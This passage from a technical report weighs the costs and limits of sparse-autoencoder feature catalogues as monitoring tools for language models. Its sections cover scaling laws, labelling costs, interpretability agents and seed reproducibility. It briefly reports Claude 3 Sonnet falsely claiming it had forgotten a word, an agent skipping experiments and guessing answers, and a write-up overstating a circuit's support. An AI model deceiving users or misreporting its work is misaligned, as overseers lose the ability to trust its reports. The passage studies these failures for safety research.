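Training a dictionary on $T$ tokens takes $12dMT$ operations without sparse routines. For a fixed subject model, $d$ is constant, but a larger dictionary has more latents and needs more training tokens. When Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries on GPT-4 until the error stopped improving, the number of tokens grew roughly as $M^{0.65}$. Compute then grows as $M^{1.65}$, so ten times as many latents need about 45 times as much compute. They point out that this pattern must break eventually, because the number of tokens per latent would keep falling. If tokens have to grow in proportion to latents, compute grows as $M^2$, and ten times as many latents need 100 times as much.

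To see what the extra latents achieve, we need a scaling law, which is an equation fitted to many training runs. Gao and colleagues fitted this one to dictionaries for GPT-4:

$$L(M,k) = e^{\,\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_M \ln M + \gamma \ln k \ln M} + e^{\,\zeta + \eta \ln k}.$$

Here $L$ is the unexplained share of the variance, or one minus the explained variance, and $k$ is the number of active latents. The fitted values are $\alpha = -0.50$, $\beta_k = 0.26$, $\beta_M = -0.017$, $\gamma = -0.042$, $\zeta = -1.32$ and $\eta = -0.085$. With $k = 50$, the equation simplifies to

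$$L \approx 1.68\,M^{-0.181} + 0.19.$$

More latents reduce the first term. The second does not depend on $M$, so it is a floor that no dictionary with 50 active latents can get below, however large. The table applies the equation to four sizes, with compute growing as $M^{1.65}$:

| Latents | Error that more latents can remove | Explained variance | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.20 | 61% | 1 |
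| 1 million | 0.14 | 67% | 31 |
| 16 million | 0.08 | 73% | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.04 | 77% | 2.9 million |

Halving the removable error takes about 46 times as many latents and 550 times as much compute. The fit uses dictionaries of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 latents, so the lower rows are extrapolations.

A second law gives the lowest error for a compute budget $C$, measured as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute:

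$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}.$$

Over the range in the study, from about a billionth to a hundred-thousandth of pretraining compute, the error falls from 0.41 to 0.24. If the curve continued to $C = 1$, where training one dictionary takes as much compute as pretraining GPT-4, about 15% of the variance would still be unexplained. Both fits have a floor, but it is 0.09 in this one and 0.19 in the other.

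These laws describe only reconstruction error, and reconstruction is only part of what a catalogue is for. Gao and colleagues warn that a larger dictionary can lower its error just by having more entries to choose from. They therefore also tested the latents, for example by checking whether any single latent could do each of 61 classification tasks. On GPT-2 small, larger dictionaries generally did better on these tests too. The largest GPT-4 dictionary had 16 million latents and took 40 billion tokens to train, but they still found that many of its randomly sampled activations did not have one clear meaning.

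### The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Anthropic's researchers studied how to divide a compute budget between more latents and more training steps. They trained many small dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer and looked for the combination with the lowest loss at each budget. The loss, which combined reconstruction error with the sparsity penalty, fell approximately as a power law in compute, and the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. Compute is proportional to latents times steps, so a dictionary ten times as large needs somewhat less than 100 times the compute, which is consistent with the 45-fold figure for GPT-4. Anthropic left the units off some of the plots to protect details of the model, so outsiders cannot use the result to calculate a budget.

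The team used the results to plan its largest run. Many of the latents in the bigger dictionaries turned out to be dead, which means that they did not fire once in a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Latents trained | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. Much of the compute therefore went into latents that did nothing. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 was half the size of the largest one, but only 7% of its latents were dead, which left about 15 million live ones. Gao and colleagues credit the low share of dead latents to starting each latent's encoder and decoder in the same direction and adding a loss term that trains dead latents on whatever the live ones fail to reconstruct.

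### A law that includes limited data

The GPT-4 law describes dictionaries with as much data as they can use. Koriagin and colleagues added a term for limited data and fitted the result to 96 runs on the middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B:

$$EV = E_\infty - A\,D^{-\alpha} - B\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-\beta}.$$

$EV$ is explained variance, and $E_\infty$ is the ceiling it would approach with unlimited latents and data. The next term is the loss from having only $D$ latents, and the last is the loss from limited training data. The fitted values are $E_\infty = 0.760$, $A = 0.328$, $\alpha = 0.486$, $B = 0.440$ and $\beta = 0.477$. They reproduce the measurements if $D$ is in thousands and $N_{\text{eff}}$ in millions.

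$N_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of activations, which counts repeated ones at a discount. If a run replays $U$ different activations $R$ times after the first pass, then

$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)\right].$$

The constant $R^{*}$ sets how quickly replay becomes less useful. It is about 24 for a dictionary of 16,000 latents and about 8 for one of 128,000, so larger dictionaries benefit less from replay. For example, eight passes over 160 million activations, or 1.28 billion training examples, train the larger dictionary about as well as 910 million fresh examples would.

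With 1.28 billion fresh activations, the dictionary of 128,000 latents loses 0.031 of explained variance to its limited size and 0.015 to limited data. The predicted explained variance is 0.714, and the measured value was 0.720. Unlimited latents and data would add only about 0.04 to the measured value.

The ceiling applies to dictionaries with 32 active latents per token. In the same study, a different kind of SAE with about 100 active latents reached 0.763, slightly above that ceiling, with only 32,000 latents in total. For 32 active latents, the GPT-4 law gives a ceiling of 0.80, which is fairly close to the study's ceiling given the different model and layer.

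The two laws differ much more on how fast a dictionary approaches its ceiling. Halving the loss from limited dictionary size takes four times as many latents in the Llama fit and about 70 times as many in the GPT-4 fit. The Llama runs covered only an eightfold range of dictionary sizes, with one run per setting. Over such a short range, quick progress toward a low ceiling can look much like slow progress toward a high one. The Llama law is a good guide to how much data a modest dictionary needs, but weak evidence about a dictionary of 100 million latents.

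### Differences between layers and the part that stays unexplained

Gao and colleagues fitted their GPT-4 law to one layer, five-sixths of the way through the model. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such a law holds elsewhere by fitting one to each of the 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 dictionaries from Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope release.

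The exponent on dictionary size, which is 0.181 for GPT-4 with 50 active latents, varied widely with depth. It was high near the input, fell in the middle layers, peaked about five-sixths of the way through and dropped again at the end. The peak was within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 value, so OpenAI's layer may be one where extra latents reduce error unusually fast. Small differences in the exponent matter because halving it squares the required growth. With an exponent of 0.09, halving the removable error would take about 2,100 times as many latents instead of 46. Anthropic chose the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet because it expected to find abstract concepts there, so the most interesting layers may also be among the most expensive to cover.

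Zaher and colleagues explain the pattern by the shape of the activations. A layer's activations lie near a surface within the space rather than filling it. The surface's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which an activation can move while staying on it, and its curvature is how quickly it bends away from a flat plane. A sum of a few latents can only reach points on a flat piece of space, so it leaves an error wherever the surface bends. In Gemma 2 9B, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation in the exponent between layers. It was also better than depth at predicting the exponent in blocks of layers left out of the fit.

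In real models, intrinsic dimension and curvature tend to rise together. To separate their effects, the researchers made 150 artificial surfaces and varied the two independently. Intrinsic dimension mainly determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, while curvature mainly determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary. The dictionaries reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

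The evidence from Gemma is less clear than the evidence from the artificial surfaces. Most layers had dictionaries of only two sizes, and the larger ones had not always received the same amount of training. Zaher and colleagues could estimate a floor at only six layers. The floors were higher where curvature and intrinsic dimension were higher, but the team does not claim the floors would persist in an infinitely large dictionary. The team also cites earlier work on the middle layers of the same models, in which one component of the error stayed roughly constant while dictionary size grew tenfold.

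Gao and colleagues suggest unstructured noise in the activations as another possible source of the floor. The explanation matters for safety because a catalogue loses nothing by leaving out noise, but if the remainder is curved structure that the subject model uses, the catalogue is missing part of the computation. In the GPT-4 law, raising the number of active latents from 32 to 512 lowers the floor only from 0.20 to 0.16, and each activation then takes 16 times as many latents to describe.

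### Which rare concepts get a latent

Explained variance is a weak measure of coverage, so Anthropic's researchers tested coverage directly. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt that named a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude then described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description specifically identified the concept.

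Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. But the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the dictionary of 34 million latents, so that dictionary lacked some concepts that the model represented.

How often a concept appears in text largely determined whether it had a latent. The team tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In every category, common concepts nearly always had a latent and rare ones usually did not. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of inclusion was slightly below

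$$p_{50} \approx \frac{1}{M_{\text{live}}},$$

where $M_{\text{live}}$ is the number of live latents. With 12 million live latents, the threshold is about one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

The rule concerns latents dedicated to one concept. A dictionary without a latent for New York City could still represent it by combining latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state". This combination would be enough for reconstruction, but someone searching the catalogue for New York City would not find an entry for it.

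A rare concept may also be absent from the training data altogether. The formula given earlier shows how likely this is for a set of 320 million activations, the upper end of the range in which Koriagin and colleagues' dictionary of 128,000 latents stopped improving noticeably. If the concept occurs once per billion tokens and the samples are independent, the chance that it is missing is

$$(1-p)^{U} = (1 - 10^{-9})^{3.2 \times 10^{8}} \approx e^{-0.32} \approx 73\%.$$

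To bring the chance of missing the concept below 1%, a developer would need about 4.6 billion samples. The chance is higher in real text because its tokens are not independent. A document that mentions a rare chemical once will probably mention it again. If the mentions come in groups of ten, there are a tenth as many separate opportunities to find one, and the chance of missing the concept rises to about 97%.

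A single appearance in the training data is also far from enough for a concept to get its own latent. The GPT-4 dictionary was trained on 40 billion tokens, so a one-in-a-billion concept would have appeared about 40 times. It would still be unlikely to get its own latent, because the roughly 15 million live latents would be used for much more common things.

### Splitting and absorption

Some of the new latents in a larger dictionary represent concepts missing from the smaller one. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the two larger dictionaries had a group of latents about earthquakes, and the smallest had nothing comparable nearby. Other new latents only divide an existing concept more finely, which is called feature splitting. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven.

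Splitting may have no natural end. Suppose a model represents the time of year as a point on a circle, and only one latent can fire at a time. Twelve evenly spaced latents, which a reader might label as the months, would leave 2.3% of the variation unexplained, and 24 would leave 0.6%. A developer could keep doubling the number of latents and get a measurably better dictionary each time, although the model would still represent only the time of year.

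A growing dictionary can also damage general latents through absorption. Suppose one latent represents cities in general and another represents what is particular to London. Text about London then activates both. But if the London latent's direction shifts to include the general city component, it can reconstruct the activation by itself. Training rewards using fewer active latents, so the "city" latent may end up firing on every city except London. Its label would look right on nearly every example, but a monitor that relied on it would miss text about London.

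Better training data does not reliably prevent absorption. In Koriagin and colleagues' tests, dictionaries of 32,000 and 64,000 latents showed more absorption when trained on more distinct activations, even though their reconstruction improved.

### Would all the features cost more than the model?

In *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024), which announced the Claude 3 Sonnet results, Anthropic wrote that finding every feature with the methods of the time would be "cost-prohibitive" because it would take far more computation than training the model had. Critics of feature catalogues can cite this as an admission from the company that had done the most to build them.

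The claim was a judgement rather than a calculation. *Scaling Monosemanticity* does not estimate how many features the model has, and says only that the team was probably orders of magnitude short of finding them all. It also specifies that "all the features" meant those in every layer.

A rough calculation for Llama-3.1 8B shows when the claim would hold. Following the threshold rule above, it assumes one live latent for each concept down to a chosen frequency. It also assumes enough training text for the rarest of these concepts to appear 1,000 times. This gives 1,000 training tokens per latent, compared with about 2,400 for the GPT-4 dictionary. Training uses sparse routines, which require about $2dM$ operations per token.

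| Rarest concept covered | Latents per layer | Tokens | One layer, relative to pretraining | All 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million tokens | 1 million | 1 billion | 0.003% | 0.04% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million | 10 billion | 0.14% | 4% |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million | 100 billion | 12% | 3.6 times |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 trillion | 11 times | 360 times |

Covering every layer takes as much compute as pretraining when there are around 50 million latents per layer. At a billion latents per layer, Anthropic's description is accurate, and the dictionary for a single layer would have about 8 trillion parameters, a thousand times as many as the model. For Llama-3.1 405B, whose pretraining took 50 times as much compute, the bottom right figure would still be about 110 times the compute used for pretraining.

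Methods have improved since 2024. The figures in the table are already based on sparse routines and no dead latents, neither of which Anthropic's team had. Dividing the dictionary among experts, which the team proposed, cut compute by about a factor of ten in tests on GPT-2 small. If that held at this scale, the bottom right figure would fall to about 36. Sharing dictionaries between layers might reduce it further, since neighbouring layers represent many of the same concepts. But covering concepts ten times rarer takes about 100 times as much compute, which would outweigh a tenfold saving.

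The larger difficulty is that "all the features" may not refer to a definite number. *Scaling Monosemanticity* questions whether this is the right way to frame the problem. If latents keep splitting, any complete list can be divided into a longer one, and the cost of completeness depends on the chosen level of detail. The claim can be tested only when someone specifies that level, for instance by asking for every concept that occurs at least once in 10 million tokens. The claim is false by a wide margin for that target on this model.

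### Covering only the relevant concepts

A safety team may not need the whole catalogue. To detect discussion of biological weapons, for example, it does not need latents for the London boroughs. It can also choose text in which the relevant concepts are more common. If a concept occurs once in a billion tokens of general text but once in 10,000 tokens of a specialist collection, then 10 million tokens from the collection contain it about 1,000 times. By the threshold rule, a dictionary of about 10,000 live latents should include it. Building this dictionary for one layer of Llama-3.1 8B takes about 50 million times less compute than building the billion-latent dictionary.

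The threshold rule may not carry over to specialist text. Anthropic's team trained its dictionaries on text very similar to the model's own pretraining data, so it could not tell whether a concept needs to be common in the dictionary's training text or in the model's. If the concept needs to be common in the model's, specialist text will help less than the calculation suggests. In the comparison of chat-formatted and general text mentioned earlier (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*), the result for refusal suggests that the choice of text makes at least some difference.

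A team that chooses its concepts in advance can also miss ones it did not think of. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it falsely claimed that it had. One of the latents active just before the answer represented internal conflict and dilemmas. When the researchers amplified this latent, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. They said they might not have thought to look for this concept beforehand. The latent came from the smallest of their three dictionaries, so a general dictionary of modest size can provide leads of this kind, although it cannot rule out a mechanism for deception.

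## Labelling, checking and researcher time

A large dictionary has millions of latents, and no team could read enough text to label them all by hand, so language models now write most of the labels, for a fraction of a cent each. Testing a label costs far more than writing it, and working out how several latents together produce an answer still takes a researcher hours.

### How a language model writes and tests a label

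Cunningham and colleagues labelled and scored their latents with a procedure that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had developed for neurons. In the scoring step, called simulation, a language model predicts the activation on each token from the label alone. According to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 with this procedure. Over 1,000 labels, or roughly one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly.

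In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to sparse autoencoders. They collected activations over 10 million tokens. For each latent, they showed Llama 3.1 70B forty passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens highlighted, and asked it for a short description. Its labels scored about as well as those written by people or by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a more expensive model.

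They also replaced simulation with cheaper tests. In detection, a language model reads the label and a mix of passages, and picks out the passages where it expects the latent to activate. In fuzzing, the model judges whether the tokens highlighted in each passage are the ones that activate the latent. A label for feminine pronouns and nouns scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. A label for nouns that refer to "people, places, ideas, or concepts" scored 0.68 and 0.56, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Across 81 labels, the cheaper tests agreed with human ratings about as well as simulation did, with correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

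### What a million labels cost

Paulo and colleagues put the cost of labelling a million latents at $200, which looks low by their own figures. Their prices for scoring with Llama 70B imply a rate of about 34 cents per million tokens. At that rate, the forty example passages for each latent would alone cost about $435 per million latents. EleutherAI, the research group behind the work, had estimated in July 2024 that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The $8,500 estimate is close to the price of writing one label per latent and testing it on only five passages.

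The table below shows the cost of a more thorough test at assumed prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, since actual prices differ between models and change often. The token counts for the tests come from Paulo and colleagues. The count for the label adds their 1,280 tokens of examples to the roughly 400 tokens of instructions that EleutherAI measured.

| Task | Input tokens per latent | Output tokens per latent | Cost per million latents |
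|---|---|---|---|
| Write the label | 1,700 | 30 | $1,850 |
| Detection, 100 passages | 17,000 | 240 | $18,200 |
| Fuzzing, 100 passages | 19,600 | 249 | $20,800 |
| Simulation, 100 passages, one token at a time | 496,900 | 46,700 | $730,000 |

Checking a label with both detection and fuzzing costs about 21 times as much as generating it, because the label takes only one request, while a fair test requires the model to read many passages.

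Labelling and scoring cost much more than training a modest dictionary. The suite for Llama-3.1 8B in the earlier worked example has 4.2 million latents and took about $1,000 in computing to train. At the prices above, labelling it would cost about $7,800 and scoring it about $164,000. Pretraining the model would cost about $2.6 million at the same GPU speed and rent, so labelling and scoring would raise the cost of the catalogue from 0.04% of the pretraining cost to nearly 7%.

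Scoring would cost about 60% less if the provider charged a tenth of the normal price for repeated text, because about 70% of the input is the same for every latent. Scoring only a random sample of 10,000 latents would cost about $390. This would show how good the labels are on average, but it would not identify the bad labels outside the sample.

Labelling a latent costs the same whatever the size of the subject model. A suite of the same kind for Llama-3.1 405B would have 16.5 million latents, and labelling and scoring them all would cost about $675,000, or 0.5% of the cost of pretraining. Aiming for completeness again makes the cost large. Labelling and scoring a billion-latent dictionary would cost about $41 million, compared with roughly $30 million to train the dictionary for one layer of the 8B model.

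### What a label can get wrong

Labels often describe only the passages on which a latent fires most strongly. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from just those passages were short and specific but failed on weaker activations. Labels written from passages across the whole range of activations had better coverage, though some were too broad to be useful. A test that uses only the strongest activations would miss the failures on weaker ones, so the test passages have to cover the whole range too.

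Rare latents are hard to label because there are few examples of them firing. In an average layer of Gemma 2 9B, about 15% of a dictionary's 131,000 latents never fired in 10 million tokens, and another 15% fired no more than 200 times. Finding forty examples of a latent that fires once in 100 million tokens takes about 4 billion tokens. A developer can avoid a separate search for examples by saving them while the dictionary trains.

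Checking a label also requires passages on which the latent does not fire. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but it would do well on randomly chosen passages because few of them contain the word. In a harder test, a language model writes new passages that fit the label, and researchers check whether those passages activate the latent. For a significant fraction of the 300 labels that EleutherAI tested this way, the model failed to write passages that did.

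Labels can also describe markup added during the labelling procedure instead of the text itself. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) used GPT-5 mini to label 36,864 latents from SmolLM2, a small open model. Several labels mention the double angle brackets that the researchers had put around active tokens to highlight them. Several others describe arrows, bullets and similar menu symbols in slightly different words, which makes the latents hard to tell apart. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) addressed this kind of inconsistency by writing labels in a structured language. These labels were as accurate as ordinary ones, and more concise and consistent.

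A label can correctly describe the inputs that activate a latent and still miss what the latent does to the output. One latent in EleutherAI's tests fired on function words and punctuation with no visible pattern, but it made the subject model more likely to produce "she" and "her". The labelling model produced the right description only when given a list of the words the latent promotes. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons and found that even the most confident labels had high error rates and little or no success in identifying what the neurons caused.

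To test a label against the output, Paulo and colleagues had the subject model write text with and without an artificial change to the latent. The score is

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{altered text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{normal text})\big],$$

where $p$ is the probability that a scoring model gives to the label after reading the text. A high score means that the change to the latent makes the label a better description of what the subject model writes. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, which suggests that some of them have a clear effect on the output even though their inputs look confusing. Unlike detection and fuzzing, this test requires new text from the subject model for every latent, so it costs more on larger models.

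A cheaper approach reads a latent's effect from the subject model's parameters. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) multiplied each latent's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into next-token scores. This gives the words that the latent promotes, without any text or labelling model. In Gemma 2, the promoted words formed a coherent group for about a quarter of the latents, although the share depends on the thresholds chosen. The predictions held up when the researchers switched these latents off. The top word's score changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for similar latents without a coherent group. Many other latents mainly affect where attention goes in the next layer, so a list of words would not describe them.

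### Hours per circuit

To explain why a model gave a particular answer, researchers need to know how its latents affect one another, so they trace a circuit, the set of components and connections that produced the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) states that understanding one circuit took "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words. The circuits captured only a fraction of the model's computation.

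Anthropic's researchers estimated in the Transformer Circuits Thread, their online journal, that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If each attempt takes three hours, whether or not it succeeds, one satisfying explanation takes about twelve hours. This time is in addition to the cost of the catalogue. The reasoning of current models can also run to thousands of words.

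Some of this work can be automated. *ADAG* (2026) computes which inputs affect each component in a circuit and which outputs the component affects, then groups components with similar profiles. This gives a person fewer parts to interpret.

### Agents that do the analysis

An AI agent can go further by planning experiments, writing the code and revising its explanation based on the results. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built agents that propose several competing labels and test them on specially written prompts. On Gemma 2 models, this gave better labels than a single request.

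*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents explain circuits. Its benchmark contains 84 small circuits made from short programs, so the function of each part was known. Given a circuit, the agents had to put each component into one of five categories and work out the overall task. Three of the four models tested also explained a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers.

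| Model | Categories correct | Tasks correct | Code that ran | Llama components: right, partly right, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 8, 2, 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 6, 3, 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1, 2, 7 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | Not tested |

The category scores are less impressive than they look, because always choosing the most common category would score 44%. The benchmark circuits are also very small, with about two components on average. Gemini identified the most tasks on the benchmark but explained only one component of the Llama circuit correctly. Its errors often came from treating signals that accompanied the answer as causes of it. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that an agent will work on a real model.

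Agents can also reach the right answer without doing the experiments. On 31 of the tasks, Khan and colleagues compared their agent, which followed fixed steps, with Claude Code, which could choose its own. Both identified 77% of the tasks. But Claude Code tested a cause by changing something inside the model in only 15 cases, and in four it guessed the task from the examples without loading the model.

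*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent with human experts on six published circuit analyses. The agent made about 14 tool calls per component and came fairly close to the experts' explanations, but it did no better overall than a single request that included a fixed set of results. Both approaches used Claude Opus 4.1, which had memorised at least one of the published circuits. Memorisation does not fully explain the accuracy on that circuit, which fell sharply when the researchers scrambled most of the experimental results.

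The published explanations were not always reliable either. Researchers had described one component as attending to the previous token, but it attended most strongly to that token in only 42% of 150 new examples. An agent that disagreed with the experts could therefore be right, and someone would have to repeat the experiments to find out.

Reviewers also have to compare an agent's conclusions with its data. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes a project whose write-up claimed strong support for a circuit that had performed worse than chance. Agents may save researchers the hours spent running experiments, but a person still needs time to check the results.

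### Which costs return with each model

Developers only have to build the labelling method once. They write the prompts, design the tests and compare the scores with human ratings, and the software then works on other models with little change. EleutherAI has published its pipeline, so other teams can skip most of this work.

Each catalogue needs labels and automated scores, which must be paid for again with a new model unless some of the old labels still apply. Labelling and scoring can cost more than training the dictionary, and most of the money goes on computing.

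Circuit tracing and tests of cause and effect are probably the largest demand on researchers' time. Reusing an old catalogue would not remove this work, because each new question about the model's behaviour requires new experiments.

A developer could therefore spend less on checking by labelling every latent cheaply and running the thorough tests only when an investigation depends on particular labels. For an investigation involving 200 latents, detection and fuzzing would cost about $8 at the prices above, leaving most of the budget for experiments and the people who review them.

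## Whether two training runs find the same features

One premise of the argument from rebuilding is that a dictionary's contents depend on the training run that produced it. Researchers can test this by training two dictionaries on the same layer of the same model, with the same text, and changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting values of the dictionary's weights. Any difference between the two sets of latents then comes from the dictionary training.

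### Three tests of sameness

Two latents can be the same in three ways:

1. They point in the same direction. The usual measure is the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.
2. They fire on the same text. To check this, researchers run both dictionaries over the same tokens and compare the two lists of strengths.
3. They have the same effect on the output. Researchers subtract each latent's contribution in turn, run the remaining layers and compare the changes.

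The direction test works only within one model, because each model has its own coordinates. The other two tests can in principle compare latents from different models.

A pair can pass one test and fail another, as in these invented cases for a layer with two numbers per activation:

| Pair of latents | Direction | Text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both point along (1, 0), but one fires on French contracts and the other on English ones | Same | Different | Different |
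| One represents French and the other legal language, in a collection where all the French texts are legal and all the legal texts are French | Different | Same | Different |
| One adds 3 × (1, 0) and the other 5 × (0.6, 0.8) to the same tokens, and later layers ignore the second number | Different | Same | Same |

In the last case, removing either latent lowers the first number by 3, and nothing later in the model depends on the second.

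Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, used two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, to measure how often latents with similar directions have the same effect. Li trained five dictionaries in each of three settings, paired their latents by direction and removed each member of a pair in turn. A pair passed if the two changes in the output differed by no more than half the size of the first change. In the three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. In the setting with the 12% pass rate, 208 of the 512 pairs with closely matching encoder and decoder directions failed.

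Li also gives a formula for the gap between two latents' contributions at the layer itself:

$$E = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

Here $c$ is the cosine similarity of the directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the two lists of strengths, and $r$ is the second latent's overall strength divided by the first's. Identical latents give $E = 0$. Counting $E \le 0.25$ as a pass disagreed with the output test for fewer than 2% of pairs in each setting, and computing $E$ doesn't require running the later layers.

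Many other studies count two latents as the same if their directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Under the formula, a pair with $c = 0.7$ has a gap of $E = 0.6$ even if the two latents fire identically ($\rho = r = 1$). Latents that these studies call "shared" are therefore similar, but a developer could not always swap one for the other.

### Dictionaries that differ only in their seed

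Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran the seed experiment on several language models. Because latents have no fixed order, they first matched them using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

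Two training runs shared only 30% of their latents for dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, and 42% for dictionaries of about 33,000 latents on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Matching each latent to its nearest neighbour, instead of requiring one-to-one matches, barely changed the result. Across nine dictionaries trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in one dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

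Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on detection. The latent matched to it in the other dictionary pointed in an almost unrelated direction. That latent's label, about characters embedded in longer words, scored 0.56. A developer who had only the second dictionary might never have learned that a latent for these citations could be found in the model.

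Overlap fell as the dictionaries grew and as more latents were active per token, but rose with longer training. The rarest latents were the least likely to have counterparts. Some of this mismatch would occur even if every latent matched a real feature. If two runs are independent, then among concepts at the threshold frequency described earlier, half of those with a latent in one dictionary will have none in the other.

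Overlap also depends on the type of SAE. Earlier studies found that more than 90% of latents were shared between seeds on GPT-2, but they used smaller dictionaries and the older ReLU design. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that ReLU dictionaries overlap more than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. Seeds probably produce different features because training can reach many different solutions of similar quality. In the later conference version, Paulo and Belrose (2026) add that TopK's sharp cut-off may make this worse.

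Seed dependence can be expensive. Suppose a developer retrains the Llama suite from the earlier worked example from scratch, and 30% of the latents in every layer have counterparts in the old suite. Even if all their labels carry over, labelling and scoring the other 70% would cost about $120,000 at the earlier prices, although the subject model has not changed.

### Which latents reappear

A comparison of two dictionaries gives an overall share but says little about any single latent. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a different seed. For each latent $i$ in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent pointing in a similar direction, again with a threshold of 0.7. If $X_i$ is that count, the estimated probability that the latent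 reappears in a new run is

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{X_i}{95}.$$

The average was about 0.75, but few latents were near it. Most reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group appeared in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if $\hat{p}_i \ge 0.95$ and unstable if $\hat{p}_i \le 0.05$. The table compares three types of SAE, including JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold for firing:

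| Type | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

ReLU dictionaries are the most reproducible, but they need about three times as many active latents as TopK dictionaries to explain a similar amount of variance. More training reduces the share of unstable latents, but in the main TopK setting that share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

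Stable latents account for most of the reconstruction. The researchers removed random groups of stable latents and random groups of unstable ones. They made the unstable groups four times as large because unstable latents fire less often and more weakly. Removing the stable latents still reduced explained variance and worsened GPT-2's predictions much more. The labels also differed. Typical unstable latents fired on fragments such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable ones fired on reflexive pronouns or on phrases such as "so as to". GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart with 88% accuracy using only their labels.

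These tests, like explained variance, average over ordinary text, so they could fail to show that an unstable latent matters for a rare but dangerous request.

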